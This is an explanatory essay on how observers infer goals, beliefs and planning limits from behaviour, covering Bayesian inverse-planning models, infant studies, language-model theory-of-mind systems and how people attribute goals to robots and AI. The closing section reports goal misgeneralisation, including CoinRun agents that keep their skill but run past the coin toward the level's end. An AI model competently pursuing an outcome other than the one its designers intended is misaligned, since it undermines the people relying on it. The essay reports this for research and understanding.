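| Agent has been inefficient before | 96.6 | 50.1 to 73.8 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their model the objects' positions and the rules for walls, keys and locks. They also adjusted its measures of surprise using 220 artificial episodes, some with implausible endings, while the networks had trained only on episodes with expected endings. Gandhi and colleagues had pointed out that inverse planning needs information their benchmark doesn't provide. The result shows that the right assumptions about agents are enough to solve these tasks, but leaves open how an infant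 or a machine could acquire them. Hein and Diepold later found, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions*, that a video transformer matched infants more closely than the earlier recurrent networks did, although its errors revealed other problems.

Near-perfect scores also don't mean the model behaves like a baby. The benchmark's answers come from psychologists' conclusions about earlier experiments, most of which showed infants richer scenes with clearer signs of life. Real infants are much less consistent, as the modest average effect in Kunin and colleagues' analysis suggests. In 2023, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues tested 11-month-olds on the benchmark itself (*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*) and found that the infants did expect the shapes to move towards objects.

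## Food trucks and failed plans: adding beliefs and mistakes

In the mazes, the agent could see everything, so the model could explain a detour only as a slip, a change of goal or an errand. But people also take detours because they don't know something. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, extended the model to cover such detours. The observer in their model jointly infers an agent's desires, beliefs and percepts (what the agent can see from where it stands).

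In their main experiment, people watched animations of a hungry student crossing a campus to get lunch. Three food trucks serve the campus, but it has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student can't see both spots from every part of campus. Participants judged from the student's path which trucks the student liked and what the student had believed about where the trucks were.

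Suppose a Korean truck is in plain view, and the student walks past it to look behind a wall. A Lebanese truck is parked there, and the student goes back to the Korean truck. The natural explanation is that the student was hoping for the third truck, a Mexican one, although it never appears in the animation.

The maze model can't produce this explanation, because a student who knew the Mexican truck was missing would take the same path whether or not they liked Mexican food. A simpler rule, that people like best whatever they end up choosing, implies that the Korean truck is the student's favorite.

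### Inferring a desire and a belief together

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, had already described an earlier version of the joint model. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, write this kind of inference in a general form, which in slightly simpler notation is

P(goal, beliefs | scene, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(b₀) × ∏ₜ [P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, sₜ) × P(aₜ | goal, bₜ)]

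Here b₀ is what the agent believes at the start, and bₜ, sₜ and aₜ are its belief, the state of the scene and its action at step t. The symbol ∏ means the observer multiplies the bracketed terms over all steps. P(goal) and P(b₀) are priors. The first bracketed term describes how the agent's beliefs change with what it sees, as when the student looks behind the wall and stops expecting a Mexican truck. The second is the probability of the action, as in the maze model, except that the agent now plans from its beliefs instead of the facts.

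Suppose, with invented numbers, that each truck is equally likely to be the student's favourite, and that the student is equally likely to expect the Mexican truck, the Lebanese truck or an empty spot behind the wall. A student who expects their favourite behind the wall goes to look with probability 90%, and any other student with probability 10%. A student who finds the Lebanese truck there turns back with probability 90% if their favourite is the Korean truck and 10% if it is the Lebanese one. The probability is 50% if their favourite is the Mexican truck, because the observer doesn't know which truck they like second best. Multiplying the probabilities of looking and turning back gives the likelihood of the whole walk for each combination of favourite and expectation.

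| Favourite | Expected Mexican truck | Expected Lebanese truck | Expected empty spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Lebanese | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Mexican | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The nine numbers add up to 0.93. The bottom row adds up to 0.55, so the probability that the student likes Mexican food best rises from 33% to 0.55 / 0.93, or 59%. The first column also adds up to 0.55, so the probability that the student expected the Mexican truck rises to 59%. Both increases come mostly from one cell, in which the student wanted the Mexican truck and expected to find it.

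In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) report that hand-built models of this kind account well for people's judgments. They also ran their own system on 78 of the food-truck animations. Its answers correlated with people's average judgments at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires.

### Weaker evidence from infants

It is much less certain that infants also take beliefs into account than that they expect efficient action. One of the best-known studies suggesting that they do, by Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), used an eye tracker to see where 25-month-olds looked before someone acted. A woman sat behind a panel with two windows, each above a box, and watched a puppet put a ball in one of the boxes. The windows then lit up, a sound played, and she reached through the window above the ball.

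In the test film, the puppet takes the ball out and leaves with it while she is turned away. She should still expect the ball to be where she last saw it, so an infant who considers her belief should look at that window. The infant can't get this right by looking for the ball, because the ball is gone. Most of the 20 infants in the analysis looked at the correct window.

Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the study with 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest. The team, which included Southgate and Csibra, used the original films and registered its analysis in advance. As in the original, they analysed only infants who had looked at the correct window in the last practice film, in which the woman knew where the ball was. This and other exclusions left 49 infants, of whom 22 looked first at the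 correct side in the test film, no better than chance.

This result is hard to interpret because only 49 of the 90 infants with usable data had looked at the correct side in the practice film, which didn't require them to think about a false belief. If infants don't look ahead even then, their eye movements in the false-belief test can't show whether they attribute beliefs. Kampis and colleagues conclude that the 2007 result should no longer count as evidence for belief attribution, and that their own result isn't evidence against it.

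Other experiments, such as Onishi and Baillargeon's, still support early belief attribution, but several other non-verbal tests of false belief have also failed to replicate. The evidence that infants expect efficient action is stronger, because that effect remains in pooled analyses.

### An agent that wastes its key

Someone who knows all the facts can still fail by planning badly. The random slips in the maze model are a better description of stumbling than of failing to think far enough ahead.

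*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans only part of the way to its goal at a time. Whenever it needs a plan, it draws a random limit on how many possible positions it can examine. It tends to examine the most promising positions first, judging each by the number of steps needed to reach it plus a rough guess at the distance left to the goal. When it reaches the limit, it heads for a promising position it has found and plans again when it arrives.

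In one of their puzzles, a maze contains three gems, some locked doors and some keys, each of which can open only one door. The agent wants the blue gem. It should first collect the two keys at the bottom of the maze, but it uses the first key it picks up on the first door between it and the gem, which brings it closer to the gem but leaves it with no way to reach it.

An observer might follow the agent like this:

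1. The agent picks up a key, which might help it reach any of the gems, so all three remain possible.
2. It walks past the door to the red gem without opening it, so the red gem becomes unlikely.
3. It opens the first door on the way to the blue gem, which makes the blue gem the likeliest goal.

The third step is to allow for bad planning. An agent that wants the blue gem and can foresee everything would never open that door with its only key, since doing so puts the gem out of reach. An observer who assumes such foresight would therefore rule out the correct goal when the agent opens the door. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that the observer thinks 60% of agents who want the blue gem would look only far enough ahead to see that the door brings them closer, and so would open it. If an agent that wants either of the other gems would open the door 5% of the time, and all three goals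 were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent wants the blue gem is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05 + 0.05), or about 86%.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their model with people's judgments of ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. The model's predictions correlated with the average judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a model that, like the maze model, attributes mistakes to noisy actions. On one path, the agent fetched a key, then turned back for another that it needed to reach the blue gem. When the agent turned back, people switched their guess to the blue gem. The noisy-action model still gave the yellow gem a higher probability, because it treats undoing an earlier step as a fairly likely slip.

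This pilot study had only eight people, so the correlations are rough. The researchers also seem to have left the noise in the rival model at a standard setting, and a better setting might have narrowed the gap. A separate test used paths that five people had produced. Three-quarters of the way through each path in the gem mazes, the limited-planning model ranked the person's real goal first 79% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

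### Where the candidate goals come from

Observers chose among three possible goals in the gem mazes and three trucks in the food truck experiments. In most situations, people have to come up with the possible goals themselves. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied how people do this. They asked 100 people to watch an agent stack lettered blocks and guess which word it was spelling. The answer could be any English word of three to eight letters, and the available blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words, depending on the scenario.

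One way to guess the word an agent is spelling is to complete the letters it has already stacked. If the agent puts I on top of N and K, "pink" comes to mind. If it then puts T on top of the P, "pink" becomes a poor guess, because an agent trying to spell "pink" would not cover the block it needed next. This is true even though I, N and K still need only a P to complete the word.

The researchers' model combines the two kinds of thinking. After each move, it uses statistics about which letters tend to follow one another to generate a few words that would complete one of the towers. It then uses inverse planning to check how well each word explains all the moves so far, and keeps the best few. The researchers compared this model with two simpler ones, one that only completes words and one that does the full Bayesian calculation for every possible word.

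They measured how much each model's guesses overlapped with people's. Two people who each write two words and share one would score 0.33. The combined model scored 0.35, the full calculation 0.31, and word completion alone between 0.30 and 0.32. Two random halves of the participants scored 0.44 when compared with each other, so even the best model missed something about how people guess.

These differences are small. Scenarios like the "pink" example give better evidence that people use inverse planning, because in them both people and the combined model found the right word considerably more often than word completion alone did. People also tended to stay with a wrong word, such as "custom", when the first few moves happened to suggest it, which is a mistake the full calculation should avoid.

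The combined model fitted best when it kept only two words at a time, and this version also best matched how much people's guesses varied. A person with two ideas in mind will often miss the right one, and evidence can't raise the probability of a goal they haven't thought of.

### Language models as a source of hypotheses

Letter statistics can be used to complete words but not to guess why a colleague left a meeting early, so researchers have begun to use language models to supply parts of the calculation.

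*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a system in which a language model lists hypotheses about what an agent wants and estimates how probable each action would be under each one. The system then applies Bayes' rule with ordinary arithmetic. In a task based on the food trucks, an agent passes up a Chinese restaurant and goes to a room from which it can see whether a Japanese one is open. It then turns back and eats at the Chinese restaurant.

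With 20 hypotheses, the system gave the ranking Japanese, Chinese, Mexican a probability of 48.4% when the Japanese restaurant was closed, and 0.3% when it was open and the agent turned back anyway. When asked for the probabilities directly, the same language model, GPT-4o, gave this ranking 1.2% in the closed case. Two other ways of prompting it produced growing confidence that the agent liked Chinese food best, which is what the simple rule that the food trucks were designed to expose would infer.

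In a second test with ten different paths, the system's probabilities correlated at 0.94 with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. Gelpí and colleagues had no human judgments for this task. They argue that the system probably matches human intuition, since Bayesian models have matched it in similar tasks, but this evidence is indirect.

Researchers compared the system with people on MMToM-QA, a set of questions about someone looking for things in an apartment. On the questions about goals, the system scored 67.5%, close to people's 74.0% and well above the 34.0% that GPT-4 scored on its own. Some of these questions involved a person with a false belief, the kind of case for which researchers had added beliefs to the model. On those, the system scored 46.6% and people scored 76.7%. The system did better than people, 80.4% to 65.0%, when the person's belief had changed along the way.

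Zhang and colleagues use a language model only to estimate how likely each action is, given a goal and a belief. They train a small model on household scenes, then adjust a much larger model's probabilities by how much the training changed the small model's. With video as well as text, their best system answered 81.3% of the MMToM-QA questions correctly, compared with 93.0% for people. These scores include questions about beliefs, so they aren't comparable with the ones above.

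In Ying and colleagues' system, the language model reads the instructions and the pictures and writes a small program specifying what the agent can do, what it can see and what it might want. A separate program then does the inverse planning, so the language model doesn't estimate any probabilities. The table gives the correlations with people's judgments for the full system, for a version in which the language model judged the answer from its own program, and for OpenAI's o3, a much larger model working alone.

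| Judgment | Full system | Without inverse planning | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: effort of crossing terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Gems: each key opens one door | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Gems: each door needs two keys | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Gems: keys are reusable | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
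| Gems: keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| Gems: two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The inverse planning clearly matters, since the version without it had the same description of the scene and did much worse. The advantage over o3 is less consistent, because o3 scored slightly higher on three of the nine judgments. All the language models compared date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't infer much from the results about how well newer ones would do alone.

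An observer's conclusions depend heavily on the rules, such as whether keys are reusable. In one maze, the agent walks up a few steps and turns right, towards a blue key. If a key works only once, people think the agent probably wants gem B, because there are closer keys for the other gems. If keys are reusable, people think gem A is about as likely, because the blue key can then open both doors on the way to it. The full system's answers changed in the same way, while the other models' answers mostly remained gem B.

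### Many minds for one path

Adding beliefs and planning limits lets the model explain behaviour that the maze model can't, but it also gives the observer more ways to explain the same behaviour. Suppose an observer in the food-truck example is certain the student expected an empty spot behind the wall. Only the last column of the first table then applies, and the Korean truck becomes the most likely favourite, at 0.09 / 0.15, or 60%. An observer who is certain the student expected the Mexican truck uses the first column and gives the Mexican truck 82%. The two observers watched the same walk and agree about how people choose, but they disagree about the student's favourite because they made different assumptions about the student's beliefs.

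The wasted key has at least three explanations. The agent may want the blue gem and plan badly. It may want the gem, plan well and wrongly believe that there is another key behind the door. Or it may plan well, know the facts and just want the door open. Each explanation makes opening the door likely, so we can't tell from this action alone which is right. But they predict different behavior in other situations. For example, telling the agent that there is no key behind the door should stop it if it had a false belief, but not if it just wanted the door open.

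Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) state in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states. They trained neural networks to infer beliefs and preferences from the routes of simulated pedestrians. The networks learned from the correct answers, which the researchers knew because they had built the simulation. No such answers exist for real people, and the researchers don't claim that beliefs and preferences can be recovered from behaviour alone.

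Their simulation assumes that each pedestrian's preferences are fixed, so if a pedestrian who often went to a particular café has stopped going, the network can treat this as a sign that the pedestrian believes it is closed. A real person might just have grown tired of the café.

The systems with language models have the same problem, but it is harder to see. In Ying and colleagues' system, the language model determines which goals and beliefs the agent could have, and the system starts by treating them all as equally likely. If the language model's program leaves out the possibility that the agent is mistaken, inverse planning can't infer it. Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may also suggest stereotyped explanations of what people want.

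Observers can sometimes use emotional reactions as evidence, as well as the path. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions*, asked participants to infer what someone had wanted and believed from their reaction to an outcome. Participants could infer desires throughout. When the person had watched the outcome but not caused it, how well participants inferred beliefs depended on whether they saw only the reaction to the actual outcome or also the reaction to the expected one. A student who looks disappointed on finding the Lebanese truck probably wanted something else, but the expression alone doesn't show which truck they had expected.

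## Boxes, robots and learning programs: when people describe a machine by its goals

Most people would readily say that a student crossing a campus wants lunch. It is harder to say what a cardboard box, a robot or a computer program wants, because its behaviour also has a mechanical explanation and the observer has to decide whether goals add anything to it. Participants in the maze and food-truck experiments did not have to decide this, because the researchers told them they were watching aliens or a hungry student.

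To find out when people decide for themselves to treat a machine as having goals, researchers have measured the words people use, the predictions they make, and what they say they believe about the machine's mind. These can differ, since a driver may say her satnav "wants" her to turn left while firmly believing that it wants nothing. Infants can't talk about goals or minds, so experiments on them measure only what they seem to predict.

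### What a box has to do

The infants in Woodward's study expected a hand to keep going to the same toy, but had no such expectation about a rod. One explanation is that infants learn about goals from people and only later extend the idea to other things. Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, tested this with a box that moved by itself and kept going to the same one of two objects. The box had no face, moved rigidly and didn't respond to anyone. Five-month-olds, the youngest infants then known to attribute goals to people, attributed a goal to the box as well, so infants that young don't need to see anything human to attribute a goal.

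The effect disappeared when the box had only one object to go to. Repeated detours can make up for the lack of a second object, as they did in Hernik and Southgate's *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*.

Seeing an object move by itself also changes what infants expect of it physically. Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon (2009), in *Young infants’ reasoning about physical events involving inert and self-propelled objects*, found that infants of five to six and a half months were surprised when an inert box reversed direction on its own, but not when a self-propelled box did. Infants seem to assume that a new object is inert until they clearly see it start moving by itself. An object can move and turn round by itself without having a goal, as a wind-up toy can.

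An experiment by Kamewari and colleagues (2005) suggests that self-movement isn't enough for goal attribution either. Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, describe how the team replaced the jumping circle with a person, a humanoid robot or a moving box. Infants aged six and a half months attributed a goal to the person and the robot, but not to the box. Csibra suspected that this was because the box's route never varied. In his version, published in 2008, the box went round the obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and even six-month-olds attributed a goal to it.

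Bennett's point about animals seeking food suggests why this small change could matter. If a box takes the same route every time, "it follows that route" explains everything it does. Once it takes two routes, the trips mainly have their end point in common, so the end point becomes useful for describing them. Infants apparently attributed a goal to the humanoid robot without seeing it vary its route. They may already have learned that things shaped like people tend to have goals. But these results come from two separate experiments, so other differences between them could matter.

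Responding to someone is another cue. Johnson, Shimizu and Ok (2007), in *Actors and actions*, showed 12-month-olds a faceless green blob. If the blob had first interacted with an adult, responding to what she did, infants took its later movements to be directed at a particular object. They did not do so if the adult had treated the blob as an agent without any response from it. Infants also attributed a goal to the blob without any such interaction if it seemed guided by what it could perceive.

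Johnson had suggested that a thing's responses show it can perceive what happens around it. This would explain why both cues work, since an agent has to locate an object before pursuing it. Beier and Carey (2013) question the assumption in this research that infants learn the same thing from watching an object respond to someone else as from having it respond to them.

Infants also seem to need fewer cues as they get older. Biro and Leslie (2007) showed infants aged 6 to 12 months a wooden rod that moved by itself and did something noticeable to a toy. The older infants attributed a goal to the rod from these cues alone, but the youngest did so only when the rod also varied how it reached the toy.

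### Launching the circle in plain view

In the 1999 film of the flying circle, infants couldn't see what had set the circle moving, so they may have assumed that it moved by itself. Biro and colleagues therefore made a film in which the cause was visible. A yellow circle rolled in and hit a small red one, which immediately flew over a column and landed next to a large blue circle. The height of the column varied, and the red circle always just cleared it.

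After the column disappeared, 42 twelve-month-olds looked longer when the red circle flew along its old curve than when it went straight. They seem to have attributed a goal to the circle even though they had just watched another object knock it into the air. This experiment had no control group of its own, so a preference for watching the curved flight could also explain the result, but that is not very likely because the control groups in the earlier films showed no such preference.

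In a second experiment, Biro and colleagues made the movement ambiguous. The red circle travelled to the blue one in a straight line with nothing in its way. For half of the 83 infants, it set off the moment the yellow circle touched it, as a billiard ball would. For the others, it waited half a second, which made it look as though it moved by itself. In the test films, the red circle either jumped over a new column, bumped into it, or jumped over empty space.

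Infants who had seen the immediate launch looked about equally long at all three films. This is surprising, because anyone who thinks of the red circle as a billiard ball should expect it to hit the column. Infants who had seen the delay looked longer at the pointless hop than at the other two. Biro and colleagues conclude that self-movement makes infants more likely to treat an ambiguous movement as goal-directed, but isn't necessary for them to do so.

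They had not predicted that the infants who saw the delay would accept the bump as readily as the jump. They suggest, though they admit this is after the fact, that the red circle might have been trying to reach the blue circle, which fits jumping, or to get away from the yellow one, which fits stopping at the column. To find out whether each infant had settled on one goal, they calculated how much longer each had looked at the hop than at the jump, and how much longer at the hop than at the bump. The two differences were strongly correlated (r = 0.825), so they concluded that individual infants had considered both goals possible.

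This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because both differences include the time spent looking at the hop. Even if an infant's looking times for the three films were unrelated, the two differences would have a correlation of 0.5 when all three times varied equally, and 0.8 when the standard deviation for the hop was twice that for the others.

Biro and colleagues also discuss a film of two discs, in which one darts about unpredictably and the other follows it at a steady speed. If self-movement is the sign of life, the fleeing disc looks alive and its pursuer could be a heat-seeking device, whereas the pursuer looks alive if the sign is adjusting to the surroundings. For infants, efficient adjustment seems to be the more useful clue to a goal. But a heat-seeking missile also adjusts efficiently, so this clue can't rule out that the pursuer is a device following a fixed rule.

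### Two sentences about a robot

Marchesi and colleagues (2019) designed the InStance test to ask adults which explanations of a robot's behaviour they prefer. Each question shows a series of photographs of iCub, a humanoid robot, with one mechanical explanation of what it is doing and one that mentions mental states. Participants move a slider towards the explanation they find more plausible. Their answers leaned somewhat towards the mechanical explanations, but they also chose some mental ones.

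This test measures whether participants prefer mechanical or mental wording, but some explanations are neither. "It's putting the cup away" explains a movement by its outcome without mentioning motors or a mind, much as infants may explain the jumping circle. A participant who thinks of iCub this way has no good place to put the slider. An answer near the middle could also mean that both explanations seem right, that neither does, or that the participant doesn't know.

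*Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) reports that people describe robots in mental terms more often when the robots look human, make eye contact, gesture or express emotion. The observer's beliefs also matter. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Spatola and colleagues in which people judged the plausibility of mental, human and spiritual interpretations of scenes with robots. East Asian participants with stronger animistic beliefs were more inclined to credit the robots with thought but not emotion, while Western participants with stronger animistic beliefs were more inclined to credit them with emotion but not thought.

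The same review describes an evolutionary explanation for how readily people see agents. Mistaking a bush moving in the wind for a predator does little harm, but mistaking a predator for the wind can be fatal, so the mind may have evolved to err towards seeing agents. Infants are more selective, though, and saw no goal in the rod, the box that never varied its route, or the blob that didn't respond. Perhaps the evolved tendency concerns whether something is alive, and working out its goal takes more evidence.

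### Watching a program learn

A reinforcement-learning program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for some results, and gradually favours the actions that bring more reward. In *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), people watched such programs improve and explained what they thought was happening.

Nine people took part in the first study. They watched a program steer a small figure across a frozen lake full of holes, and described what they saw in interviews of about 45 minutes. The program keeps a table of how much reward it can expect from each move on each square, and corrects the table as it goes. The researchers sorted the participants' 264 statements by theme:

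- 50 were about how the program made decisions, such as "It is just trying out different moves".
- 36 were about what it knew, for instance that it had memorised which squares to avoid.
- 23 were about its goals, for instance that it was trying to avoid the ice.
- 18 were about how it learned, for instance that it was matching actions to situations.

The rest didn't fit any of these. People talked about goals, but more often about knowledge and decisions. One of the questions was what was going on in the "brain of the agent", which doesn't encourage a mechanical answer. Hilpert and colleagues acknowledge that their wording and the human-looking figure may have influenced the answers.

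Some participants thought the program was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible. Hilpert and colleagues point out that the reward didn't include safety. But in the standard version of this game, falling into a hole ends the attempt without a reward, so a program that gets better at earning the reward will also look more careful. The participants had noticed a real pattern, but may have mistaken a way of earning the reward for the program's goal.

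The second study replaced the figure on the ice with service robots and avoided the word "brain". Thirty-four people recruited online watched a simulated robot learn to clean up dirt without breaking vases, and a simulated arm learn to push a box of medicine across a table. They saw clips from the beginning, middle and end of each robot's training. After each clip, they rated from 1 to 7 how relevant the four themes were to the robot's learning, and answered an open question about each theme.

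On average, people rated every theme's relevance above the neutral score of 4 at all three stages, and the ratings tended to rise as the robots improved. Their 816 answers contained 1,105 separate statements. Some goals they named were results, such as finding the exit. Others were ways of performing the task, such as pushing the box quickly, or learning about the room. By the last clips, hardly anyone said that the robot lacked knowledge or that its goal was to learn about its surroundings.

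These answers are poor evidence that people would choose to describe the robots by their goals. Participants had already read in the instructions what each robot was supposed to achieve and what it received rewards for, and they then answered the question "What goals do you think the robot has in this video?" People who are asked this will usually name a goal. Some still refused to, which is more informative. One wasn't sure that the robot had "any idea of a goal in mind".

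The study is more useful for showing how easily people switch between levels of description. When Hilpert and colleagues asked about goals, people said the robot wanted to push the box quickly. When they asked how it learned, people said it learned by trial and error, or from positive and negative feedback. The answers about learning fairly summarize the algorithm in everyday language and are close to Dennett's design stance. Only eight answers named machine learning or reinforcement learning, even though everyone had read an introduction to it. The same people described the same clips in both ways, depending largely on which question they were asked.

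One researcher did most of the sorting, and Hilpert and colleagues did not measure whether independent coders would agree, so the exact numbers in each group are weaker evidence than the examples.

### A compliment about fried chicken

If someone writes that they ate fried chicken all day and a friend replies "You ate so healthily!", the friend is obviously joking. Rao and colleagues tested whether people read such a reply the same way when they believe an AI wrote it. They assigned 59 Mandarin speakers to read short exchanges either between two people or between a person and an AI companion. Both groups saw the same replies, which the researchers had prepared in advance. In half of the 80 test exchanges, the reply contradicted what the person had just said.

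Afterwards, the participants read the exchanges again and explained the replies that didn't fit. The table shows how often they chose each explanation.

| Explanation | Reply from a person | Reply from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 842 | 634 |
| Misunderstanding | 177 | 455 |
| Politeness | 102 | 40 |

Each group had read roughly 1,200 contradictory replies. People saw irony in about 70% of the replies they thought a person had written and about 55% of those they thought an AI had written. They saw a misunderstanding in about 15% of the person's replies and 39% of the AI's. The difference in politeness was not quite statistically significant. When people saw irony, they were as likely to call it sarcastic rather than humorous whether they thought a person or an AI had written the reply. Rao and colleagues conclude that people take only a partial intentional stance towards an AI.

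This is a reasonable name for the pattern, but it assumes that "misunderstanding" is the non-intentional answer. Someone who says the AI misunderstood also treats it as an agent with beliefs, one that was trying to pay a compliment but was wrong about what the person had eaten. A mechanical explanation would be that the program had learned to produce compliments after remarks about food. People who thought this could only choose "others".

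The difference could also come entirely from what people expect of chatbots. Readers favored irony over misunderstanding by about 4.8 to 1 in the human group and about 1.4 to 1 in the AI group. Under Bayes' rule, this gap could appear even if they reasoned about both speakers in exactly the same way, as long as they initially expected the ratio of misunderstandings to jokes to be about three and a half times as high for an AI as for a person.

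Rao and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the participants' scalps while they first read the replies. Between 150 and 300 milliseconds after the key word appeared, an ironic reply produced a larger positive signal than a literal one. The difference was 0.50 microvolts when readers thought a person had written the reply and 0.21 when they thought an AI had. Between 450 and 900 milliseconds, the differences were 0.62 and 0.35. Researchers often link a late signal of this kind, the P600, with the effort of rejecting the literal meaning and working out what the speaker intended.

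On its own, the smaller late response to the AI fits the idea that readers looked less hard for an intention. But people who considered AI more trustworthy or sincere also showed a smaller late response to the AI's irony, which Rao and colleagues interpret as a sign that these readers understood it with less effort. A smaller response is therefore treated as evidence of less intention-reading when comparing the two speakers, but of easier intention-reading when comparing readers. Both may be true, but we can't tell from the size of the response which is happening in a given reader.

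The results from the recordings are probably also less certain than the reported statistics imply. The analysis combined more than 260,000 measurements, but they came from 59 people. The final model also doesn't allow for some people reacting more strongly to irony than others, which matters when the two groups contain different people. The study wasn't preregistered either. The answers about irony and misunderstanding are easier to interpret and are better evidence that people treat the two speakers differently.

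### When words, predictions and beliefs come apart

Other experiments that Rao and colleagues describe show why none of these measures can replace the others. In a study by Nass and colleagues, people rated a computer's performance more highly when that computer asked for the rating than when a second computer or a paper questionnaire did. They were being polite to it, as they would be to a person. Their politeness doesn't show that they thought it had feelings to hurt, since they may have been following a social habit without considering the question. In a later brain-imaging study, people's ratings did not distinguish a chatbot from a human, but activity in brain regions associated with thinking about other minds did.

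Statements about a machine's mind can also mean several things. Freire and colleagues separate agency, which includes planning and self-control, from experience, which includes pain and pleasure. Someone can say that a chatbot has plans and deny that it feels anything, so asking whether it "has a mind" combines two questions. Freire and colleagues also separate "as-if" descriptions of a system's goals from claims about the capacities behind its behaviour. You can't tell from the words which of these a speaker means. Most people who say "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" probably aren't making a claim about the program's intentions, even though the sentence describes it as a speaker.

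If people attribute goals to work out what a system will do next, their predictions matter most. Hilpert and colleagues mainly asked participants to explain the robots' behaviour, but a small change would test what they predict. Suppose the arm has learned to push the box of medicine to the edge of the table, and someone then marks a new target on the other side. Participants who really think the arm is trying to deliver the medicine should expect it to push the box to the new target, while those who think it has learned a particular movement should expect it to push the box to the old place. Participants couldn't tell from the clips which view was right, because the box and the target had been in the same positions throughout training.

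## The game agent that ran past the coin: choosing the wrong goal

To learn whether the arm was trying to deliver the medicine, someone would have to move the target and watch what the arm did. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of test in a video game called CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

CoinRun is a simple platform game described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts each level on the far left and has to collect a single coin on the far right, which is the only source of reward. There are fixed and moving obstacles in between, and hitting one kills the character. The level also ends after 1,000 time steps.

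Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, each with the coin at the right-hand end. (In reinforcement learning, "agent" means the program that acts, and doesn't imply that it has goals.) The agents learned to get past the obstacles and reach the coin. The researchers then moved the coin to a random place that the agents could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

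This is the best-known example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues an outcome other than the intended one. The agents had kept their skill, or they would have died on the way or got stuck. Langosco and colleagues think that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one can use its abilities to bring about something bad. The reward was correct, since only reaching the coin earned one. But in training, an agent that headed for the end of the level got exactly the same rewards as one that headed for the coin.

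When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread across only the rightmost fifth of the level could later collect them anywhere.

Varying the goal's position during training worked more slowly in a maze game. Agents trained with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, agents still relied on location until that region was quite large.

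### What agents carry over from training

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agents went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour seemed to matter more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in their own mazes. An observer who knows what object an agent learned to reach may therefore not know which of the object's features the agent will follow.

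Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Twelve agents trained on one goal, and the other 96 trained on a second goal after the first. Each agent then ran through mazes containing two objects, covering 276 pairs. The researchers gave every object a score for each agent and assumed the agent would choose object A over object B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(score B − score A)), the softmax rule again. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. The predictions were right for about 90% of those pairs, although nothing in the training had required the agents to choose consistently between objects.

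Agents that had first learned to reach one object and then another also still tended to favour features of the first. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value the second object's new feature much less than it otherwise would have. An observer who knows only the latest stage of training could easily predict the wrong choice. These were small agents in toy mazes, though, so the result is only weak evidence of how strong such effects are in larger systems.

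To diagnose a wrong goal, researchers also have to show that the agent hasn't just become incompetent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which compares training methods, describes one way to do this. The researchers first checked that their agents did well in levels where the intended and suspected goals lead to the same behaviour. Then, in levels where the goals conflict, they measured how well the agents did at the suspected goal, which they had never used in training. The agents that earned less of the intended reward tended to do better at the suspected goal, so they had kept at least some of their skill.

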